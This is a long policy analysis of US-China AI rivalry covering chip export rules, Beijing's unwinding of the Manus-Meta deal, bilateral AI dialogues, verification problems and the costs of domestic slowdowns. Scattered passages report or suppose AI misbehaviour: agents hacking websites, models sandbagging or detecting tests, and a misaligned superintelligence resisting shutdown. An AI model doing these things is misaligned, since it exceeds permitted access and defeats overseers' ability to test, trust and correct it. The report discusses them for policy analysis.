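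The US government has also rewarded cooperation. In July 2026 it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced AI chips without licences, according to press releases from BIS (2026). The Emirates had promised to prevent diversion and to invest in American data centres. Their close military partnership with the United States also helped, so Malaysia could not easily get the same terms.

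### How China undid the Manus sale

China's order of 27 April 2026 had a much narrower target than the American rule. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, banned foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel its sale to Meta. The decision came from the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, according to Lim's (2026) *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*.

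Beijing's use of an investment review was bold because Manus was legally Singaporean, its buyer was American and the deal was already complete. Officials cited only "laws and regulations". They probably reasoned that Manus was still a Chinese business for this purpose because its engineers had first developed its products in China. On that reading, a company's early work in China stays under Beijing's control even if the company moves its legal home abroad.

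China also had practical leverage. The Financial Times reported that officials had summoned the two founders from Singapore to Beijing in March, a month before the order, and could therefore bar them from leaving. China had less leverage over Meta, whose social networks do not operate in mainland China. But Chinese companies that sell abroad advertise on those networks, and their spending has provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue in recent years. It is unclear how much this influenced Meta, which said it expected "an appropriate resolution".

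By 12 August Manus had announced that it would cancel its sale to Meta and become independent again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Unwinding a finished takeover can take years if the owner fights it, but this one took less than four months. It probably helped that Meta got its money back and had little to gain from a long dispute with Beijing.

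Singapore did not defend Manus when China blocked its deal with Meta. On 6 July Singapore's national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had not broken local law and that the home country decides whether a technology company may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He added that Singapore respects the security concerns of both China and the United States. This is a prudent position for a small country that trades with both, but it also shows Chinese founders that a Singaporean address will not protect them from their own government.

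### Limits on American money

Beijing may be turning the Manus decision into a general policy. Three days before the order, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators planned to stop technology companies from accepting American capital without approval. They had already told some AI companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, not to take it. Lim quotes Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, who expects Beijing to set clearer rules in advance to avoid having to intervene after a sale.

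The United States already restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, so both governments would be blocking the same money. Washington fears that American investors will strengthen a rival, while Beijing fears that they will take the best companies away. The combined effect on strong companies may be modest. Manus, for example, raised a large new round within two months of regaining its independence. Losing foreign investors would hurt weaker start-ups more, because Chinese funds have much less to spend than American ones.

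### What gives each government its power

| Source of power | United States, over foreign data centres | China, over Manus and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong, because operators want Nvidia's next generation | None |
| People | Weak, because most operators and their staff are abroad | Strong, because both founders were in Beijing |
| Operations at home | Strong over Nvidia and American cloud companies | Some, because Manus developed its first products in China |
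| Market access | Some, through trade blacklists and import restrictions | Some, through Chinese companies' advertising on Meta |

American power to enforce rules abroad comes mostly from chips, and US law can cover even a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology. For example, the German company Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million. Bosch had reported the sales itself, which is some evidence that foreign companies take these rules seriously.

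Fines deter illegal exports less than their size suggests. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million of machines to China through South Korea without a licence. That was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. A seller that makes a 50% profit on an illegal sale would still make money, on average, if it thought BIS had less than a one-in-four chance of catching it. The penalty also came about four years after the shipments, which took place in 2021 and 2022. For most data centres, losing access to Nvidia's next chips would cost more than a fine, and would happen sooner.

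Data centre operators depend on Washington as long as they plan to buy more American chips. An operator that plans to close once its current machines wear out has much less to lose by defying it. Beijing's hold over the Manus founders was more immediate, but this kind of power covers fewer people, because Beijing can stop founders from leaving only if they have returned to China.

### Where enforcement runs out

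Neither government can control published weights once people have downloaded them. A Malaysian company can download Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, run it on American chips and sell the service to Malaysian customers. The remote-access rule does not seem to apply, because no Chinese company receives any computing power. If Moonshot AI rented the same machines to serve the same customers, the machines' operator could need a licence. The rule therefore gives Chinese labs a reason to publish their models and let foreign companies run them. BIS also used the rule to formally repeal the Biden administration's control on exporting the weights of closed models.

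Companies that start abroad are almost as hard to control. If Chinese engineers found a company in Singapore with local investors, Beijing has no Chinese-made technology to claim, though it can still put pressure on founders who visit or have family in China. The company could also rent American chips, because American suppliers check a customer's headquarters and owners, not its founders' nationality. Manus may now find it harder to rent those chips than when Meta owned it, because its new owners include Tencent, a Chinese company.

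In the long run, substitutes for Nvidia's chips could weaken American control most. If Huawei could export good chips in large numbers, data centres that wanted Chinese customers would not need Nvidia or American licences. Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so Chinese labs that lose rented capacity in February will mostly have to compete for scarce chips in China. Judging by Moonshot's August contract, prices there were already several times the American rate. If they rise much further after 17 February, Chinese labs probably have no good substitute yet. If they barely change, either BIS has granted many licences or the renting has continued without its knowledge.

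## Can Washington and Beijing agree on limits while they compete?

Washington and Beijing can probably agree on small things. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI's dangers and to warn each other about incidents, but by early December 2026 they had not agreed to any limit on what either may build. Such a limit would need checks that neither government can carry out today and that both would dislike. Agreements that need little checking are much more likely.

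### The record since 2024

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since the United States had already made the commitment for its own forces in 2022 and no government has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The Lima agreement still appears to be the only limit on AI that both governments have put in writing.

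Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Every other military use |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | To start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Its agenda and date |
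| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | To hold the next exchange by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | To cooperate more on AI, according to China; to keep people involved in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | A written text on the military point |

The Washington summit produced the most detailed wording. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries will set up a separate channel for incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) is nearly identical, except that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence"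 and Xinhua kept "AI". Negotiators had earlier discussed notices for incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Neither the White House account nor the Chinese one includes restrictions on what companies may develop.

China's commerce ministry says the first session of the dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Both governments then confirmed a session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits the ministry's account, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration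 regarded the November talks as the first. Neither government seems to have published an account of the November session by 5 December, so it may have taken place without an announcement, been postponed or been cancelled.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even less certain. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the meeting mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding would cover far more than the Lima sentence but demand less, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets every few seconds would still count as "involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count and how much human participation is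 enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim, and any army that faces it, will be tempted to make human approval a formality.

### What each government says it wants

Trump is willing to talk but not to slow down. The day after the Washington summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what most tests show, and cited it as a reason to share little: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In Shenzhen, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them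 together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, treats competition and shared risk as compatible. In a speech on 10 November he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences but said he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less enthusiastic, saying the same day that the two sides had heard each other's views at a technical level and had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

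Xi's main message is that AI must always remain under human control. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure this and guard against AI's safety risks together, according to Global Times (2026). China also wants a formal international system centred on the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its home. Its declared aims are to share the benefits of AI, help poorer countries build their own capacity and align national rules. Such an organisation would suit a country whose companies give their models away, but it is very hard to reconcile with Trump's position on global regulation. As Beijing has described it, the organisation would not inspect anyone, so even American membership would do little to enforce a limit.

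Chinese experts often see American talk of slowing down as an attempt to contain China. Their suspicion is understandable, because a pause would preserve the American lead and because Anthropic, which often warns about AI's dangers, also wants tighter chip controls. Trump has a similar suspicion of China. After the September summit he said, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading". Both suspicions can be sincere, so each government starts out seeing the other's proposals for restraint as a trick.

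### The trouble with counting AI

American and Soviet negotiators could limit missile launchers partly because satellites could see the silos. An AI treaty would have to limit the models' abilities, the models themselves or the chips that train them.

Both governments care mainly about what AI models can do, which is also the hardest thing to measure. A test score depends on which questions the testers choose and which tools they give the model. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test to hide its abilities.

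The models themselves are computer files, and even the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, fit on one hard drive. A government could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy, and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

Chips are the best candidate for a limit, because they are physical objects from a handful of factories and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. But inspectors would have to find nearly all of them. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has the equivalent of about 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. If inspectors accounted for 99% of these, the missing 46,000, running at a third of their top speed, could carry out 10^26 operations in about two and a half months. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train. If the United States has five times as much computing power,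 as one estimate implies, its missing 1% could do the same in about 15 days. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the Americans more closely than the Chinese, which it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept.

A full count would be difficult for Beijing too. The Institute for Progress forecasts that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power will come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. To declare everything, China would have to list chips that reached it illegally and ask other countries to open their data centres.

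Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. An inspector who saw enough of the software to tell the difference could probably learn something about how a lab trains its models. Trump's reluctance to "open it up" is therefore an obstacle to any limit on training, and it grows with the American lead. Monitoring devices inside the chips could reveal less, but Chinese officials already worry that American chips contain hidden vulnerabilities and would be unlikely to welcome a built-in monitor.

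Washington accuses Chinese companies of smuggling chips and copying American models, while Beijing has watched Washington change its chip rules almost every year. Game-theory models of the race suggest that the two sides could show restraint if they trusted each other enough, but most of this history reduces trust.

### The same people negotiate chips and safety

Before the Beijing summit's results were clear, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings, to create a better atmosphere for the AI talks (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The governments instead made the AI dialogue part of the trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue and also negotiate over tariffs.

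Bessent's position is especially awkward because his department helped write the rule on renting chips abroad, which the United States issued three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips. She added that the Chinese see a fight within the American government and "don't really know who they can talk to".

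So far the damage looks limited. On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a few days before the suspension was due to expire. It could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse. Beijing apparently thinks that Trump is its best protection against officials who want tighter controls. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

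That protection may not last. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that time to preserve the détente is running out, and he expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship after the new Congress meets. A dialogue that depends on the trade talks could end if the détente does.

Discussing AI safety and trade together may also help, because officials can offer chip licences or tariff cuts in return for safety measures. A separate meeting of technical experts might produce good ideas that nobody has the power to adopt. The Geneva talks were separate from trade and produced no agreement.

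### Fear of accidents and outsiders

The best reason to expect some agreement is that a few dangers threaten both governments without benefiting either. Runaway AI agents are the clearest example. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government responsible would have no clear way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

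A warning sent through the incident channel would have limited value, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. The warning would be more credible if it arrived before the victim noticed the intrusion and included details that helped to stop it. But a government that sends such details reveals a weakness in its own systems, so it will be tempted to wait.

The channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls for "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. Regular test messages would be an easy way to start one. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times article, asks whether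 a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. Neither government has publicly said.

Both governments also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with access to strong models. In May Bessent said that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That goal conflicts with China's support for open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so a serious protocol would require much more from Chinese companies than from American ones. Beijing might agree to keep the most dangerous abilities out of published models, but it is unlikely to stop publishing models.

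Another reason for Washington to talk is that the talks give it valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese negotiators can presumably see this too, which gives them a reason to say less.

### From incident notices to training caps

The table ranks possible agreements by how much each side would have to check, starting with the least.

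| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of serious incidents | Almost nothing, since the victim can compare a notice with its own records | Agreed in principle |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Nothing, since each side uses them at home | Likely; Bessent expects it |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Little, since each side wants this control for itself | Agreed in 2024 |
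| Minimum tests before a model's release | Whether companies really ran the tests | Possible |
| No publication of models with certain dangerous abilities | What a published model can do, which anyone can test | Possible but costly for China |
| Human control of other military decisions | How weapons and command systems work, which armies keep secret | A promise at most |
| Caps on training | Nearly every advanced chip and what it is doing | Very unlikely for now |

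An agreement on minimum tests before release would be the most interesting of these because it would be the first to affect what companies do. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Such an agreement could build on China's existing reviews of models before public release and on leading American companies' promises of outside audits of their safeguards.

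Chinese models would be easier to check than American ones. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, so British and American testers were able to examine it within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve customers in China, so Chinese testers would need special access to their models. Neither side could see models that companies use only internally, and those may be the strongest.

The two countries would have to agree on what a training cap should limit before they could discuss inspections. A maximum of 10^25 operations would have ruled out xAI's Grok 4 but allowed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which is almost as capable. American negotiators would see that as favoring China. Freezing abilities at today's level would instead require China to accept second place. Even a cap that both sides considered fair would need frequent revision, because as algorithms improve, the same number of operations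 produces a stronger model. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" any time soon, according to The Straits Times.

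## Does regulating or slowing down at home hand the lead to a rival?

Most AI rules would not make the United States lose its lead, because audits, incident reports and liability barely slow frontier research. Limits on training or research computing would shrink the lead, but by less than they slow American labs, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would slow down too. If the United States alone paused for several years, China would probably take the lead. Whether that would be worse than racing depends on how likely a race is to end in war or in AI that nobody controls.

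### The case against restraint

People who oppose limits on AI usually argue that rivals will not stop, whatever the United States does, and that companies that dislike American rules can take their work elsewhere. They conclude that restraint at home makes nobody safer and only changes who leads.

Trump relied on this reasoning in May 2026, when he postponed an order on government reviews of new models because he did not want anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. As Ferguson recounts, the weaker order he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models voluntarily, 30 days before release. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million in a year to argue that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

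Legislators have heard this argument mostly from people the rules would bind. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and Leach found that stricter approaches were portrayed as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

### Would Chinese labs carry on at the same speed?

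Chinese labs would probably slow down if American labs stopped, though hardly anyone expects them to stop too. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of about seven, if they could not learn from American work. If American labs kept building at full speed but held each new model back for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each one, so the gap might stay the same or even widen.

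Limits on research itself would shrink the lead more. The Institute for Progress assumes that a 16-fold advantage in compute would give American labs a 13-month lead, that each halving of the advantage would shorten the lead by three and a quarter months, and that distillation would let Chinese labs close about half of it. The table applies these assumptions to a cut in American research compute and shows roughly where the lead would settle after many months.

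| American research compute | Lead if distillation always recovers half | Lead if distillation always recovers 6½ months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6½ months | 6½ months |
| Halved | 5 months | 3¼ months |
| Cut to a quarter | 3¼ months | None |

The middle column seems more realistic, because a follower has less to copy from a leader that is barely ahead. Even so, a cut to a quarter would halve the lead.

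*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by treating compute, not time, as the real American advantage. It estimates that the US has nine times China's compute, but that a leading American lab has only 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Because researchers cannot split every problem into parallel experiments, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root. An American lab that had fallen level with its Chinese rival could therefore move about 70% of its research compute to safety and security and still keep pace.

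That calculation has weak points, some of which Parrack raises as objections. China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, and four Chinese labs of that size would together have more compute than one American lab. Export controls might also fail, which would shrink the ratio.

A more worrying possibility is that Chinese labs no longer need much help. ChinaTalk finds that they are closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes, tests and corrects software by itself. This skill matters most for using AI to build better AI, and American labs have trouble protecting it. They can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the edits and commands it produces, and Chinese labs can train on those.

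Slowing down is also different from stopping. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower catches up with the stopped leader in 12 months. After that it would advance more slowly because it would have nobody left to copy, but nobody would be ahead of it. The claim that rivals will not stop is therefore a good argument against a long American pause but a poor one against a modest slowdown.

### Could American companies leave?

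American frontier developers would find it hard to escape American rules, because their staff, investors and biggest market are in the United States and their chips are subject to American export law. A company that trains on hundreds of thousands of chips cannot move to Singapore in a few months, as a start-up of 20 people can.

Researchers could leave one by one, though few have gone to China so far. Qian cites research finding that, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and have too few chips for researchers to try many ideas. A strict limit on American research would make American jobs less attractive, but it would not give Chinese labs more chips.

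The argument that rivals will not stop is stronger for companies than for countries. A company that holds back a model can lose customers within weeks to a competitor in the same city. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. In 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But when testers later said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, OpenAI released it anyway. This is a reason for a law that binds every American developer, since none would then lose customers to a less careful American rival.

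### Which rules slow frontier work

Politicians often use "regulation" to cover rules that differ widely in how much they would slow an AI lab.

| Rule | What changes inside the company | Effect on frontier research |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Staff write up what went wrong | Almost none |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Outsiders inspect records and question staff | Almost none |
| Liability for harm | Lawyers and insurers influence what the company releases | Probably small |
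| Tests before release | Customers wait for new models | Small, since research goes on |
| Waiting period before a new model may help with research | Researchers use the previous model for longer | Moderate |
| Cap on research compute | Researchers run fewer experiments | Large |
| Pause in development | Models stop improving | Total while it lasts |

The best evidence on audits comes from Anthropic, which has given embedded outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. The scrutiny may still have slowed Anthropic, but not by much.

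The effect of liability is harder to judge. A company that expects to pay for damage will be more careful about releasing a model, but it can keep training the next one. The effect could be larger after a disaster, when one verdict might threaten a company's survival.

Audits matter more as a foundation for stricter rules, because a government cannot limit research compute without knowing how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Larsen and Dean would cap capabilities research at 15% of compute.

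*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related rule. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Few would choose to give away their best capabilities work by labelling it safety, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety. An alternative rule would let companies automate their research only with AI models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

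OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting training by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but less than other limits, partly because a company could game the measure. The limit would also miss much of what labs now do, because perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Qian, projected that pretraining would fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, as the companies put more into later stages.

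### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it pursues the goals its makers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because, he said, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

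The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

Both figures can be right, because Amodei counts the days until one training run starts and Lifland estimates when AI will reach a dangerous level. Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods on smaller and existing models, so the run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn. Three days is about 7% of six weeks, which would imply that only a small part of Anthropic's progress depended on starting the run on time. Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI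 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A waiting period slows AI development more than a single delay because it applies to every new model and to AI itself, the tool that speeds up research most. Anthropic will also try this, by waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay is about twice the wait because the lost time accumulates over several generations of models. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay.

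The table compares the estimates with a seven-month American lead. The ranges are rough because the milestones differ, from AI that can automate all AI research to superintelligence.

| Restraint | Estimated delay | Delay as a share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | About 1% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 to 5 weeks | 7% to 17% |
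| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 to 5 months | 30% to 70% |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year | More than the whole lead |

Only the cap comes near the "year or two" that Amodei, in an earlier essay, hoped to gain from pacing. Chinese labs would have weaker American models to learn from during a year's delay, so China would not necessarily end up five months ahead. A cut from 64% to 15% is slightly more than fourfold, so on the assumptions above the lead would shrink to about three months or disappear. All these estimates come from one group's model, which assumes that AI will soon speed up AI research a great deal. If it does not, waiting periods will cause little delay, but skipping them will also be less dangerous.

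Days of delay don't fully measure what Anthropic gained. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News. Better security also protects the American lead, because a stolen model could wipe out months of it in a day.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point and adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, as a business risk. It still concludes that Anthropic moved the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors did not treat the delay as costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, though index funds also had to buy them that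 day.

Developing AI at full speed can also cause delays, which people usually overlook when they compare it with restraint. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If a steadier pace had prevented even some of these problems, a short slowdown might not have set OpenAI back at all.

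### Three dangers of a race

In an October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, Rendall and colleagues reject the conclusion of the argument against restraint, that slowing down changes only who leads. They argue that a race could leave the United States behind, start a war, or end with nobody in control of AI.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing yet, so American talk of a race could provoke China, the only rival able to win, into racing.

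A race could lead to war because it speeds up military AI and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its military systems. Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

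Unlike earlier arms races, the AI race carries the danger of losing control of AI. Developers reward a model for what it does, but they mostly cannot see why it does it, so a model that behaves well in training may behave differently later. Testing does not solve the problem because frontier models can often detect it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal. A race leaves less time to solve these problems and makes it harder for the two countries to work on them together. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

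If people lose control of an AI, it matters little which country built it, so restraint can change the outcome for everyone even if it also changes who leads. This argument does not depend entirely on superintelligence. *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) dismissed the idea of a robot uprising but warned that belief in a race would lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use.

The paper is weakest on China's intentions, because a senior Chinese official and some Chinese companies began to talk more as if they were in a race in the autumn of 2026. If China is already racing, American restraint cannot prevent a race, though it could still reduce the chance that an American company loses control of its AI. The paper is also weak on how likely such a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that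 the risk is large or that it does not exist. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can accept the rest of their argument and still want to race, at least if they also think war is unlikely.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race. He said a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for example by doing extra work on alignment during an intelligence explosion, and that Washington could then use its strength to set up an international system of safety rules.

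Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on several unlikely events. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting American rules or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator within the United States, even if it also protected the country from a foreign one.

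The main difficulty is that whoever is ahead may be unwilling to give up any of the lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Without a set number, a government can always decide that its lead is still too small. In September 2026 Trump cited the US lead as a reason to share little with China, not as a chance to take more care. Anthropic's delay shows that a company may voluntarily give up some of its lead, but six weeks is short, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

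The American lead may also be too short for the work of making superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks this work will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead over China, and therefore wants an agreement with Beijing. Amodei suggests that the right choices could make the risk very small, and says little about needing China's help. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. A lead in compute might allow enough time if alignment takes a year, but no plausible lead would if it takes ten.

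### Five courses

The main policy proposals rest on different assumptions about how long the rivalry will last and how easily companies can move.

| Course | What it assumes about the rivalry | What it assumes about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | It is short, and someone will soon win for good | They will leave if the rules are strict |
| Deny rivals technology | It lasts long enough for a chip shortage to hurt, but ends before China can make its own chips | Chinese companies cannot get around the controls abroad |
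| Slow down alone | It outlasts the slowdown | American companies cannot take frontier work abroad |
| Agree limits | It is long, so both sides have future cooperation to lose | Neither country's companies can escape to a third country |
| Compete on use and resilience | It is long and has no finish line | It matters little where developers are, as long as they keep selling or publishing good models |

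A country that accelerates in a long rivalry takes large financial and safety risks for a lead that disappears within months. If it drops useful rules to keep companies from leaving, and they would have stayed anyway, it loses the benefits of those rules and gains nothing. Even if a country can win the race outright, it benefits only if it can control the AI it has built.

Anthropic has made the best-known case for denying China technology. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage in compute. If the rivalry lasts for decades, however, China will probably build its own supply and the United States will lose its leverage.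 If Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them, the controls cost American firms sales without denying China much computing power.

Denying China compute can also support a slowdown. Parrack's calculation depends on the American compute advantage, and Amodei wants export controls to give American companies room to slow down. But denial could replace a slowdown if Washington keeps wanting a bigger lead first.

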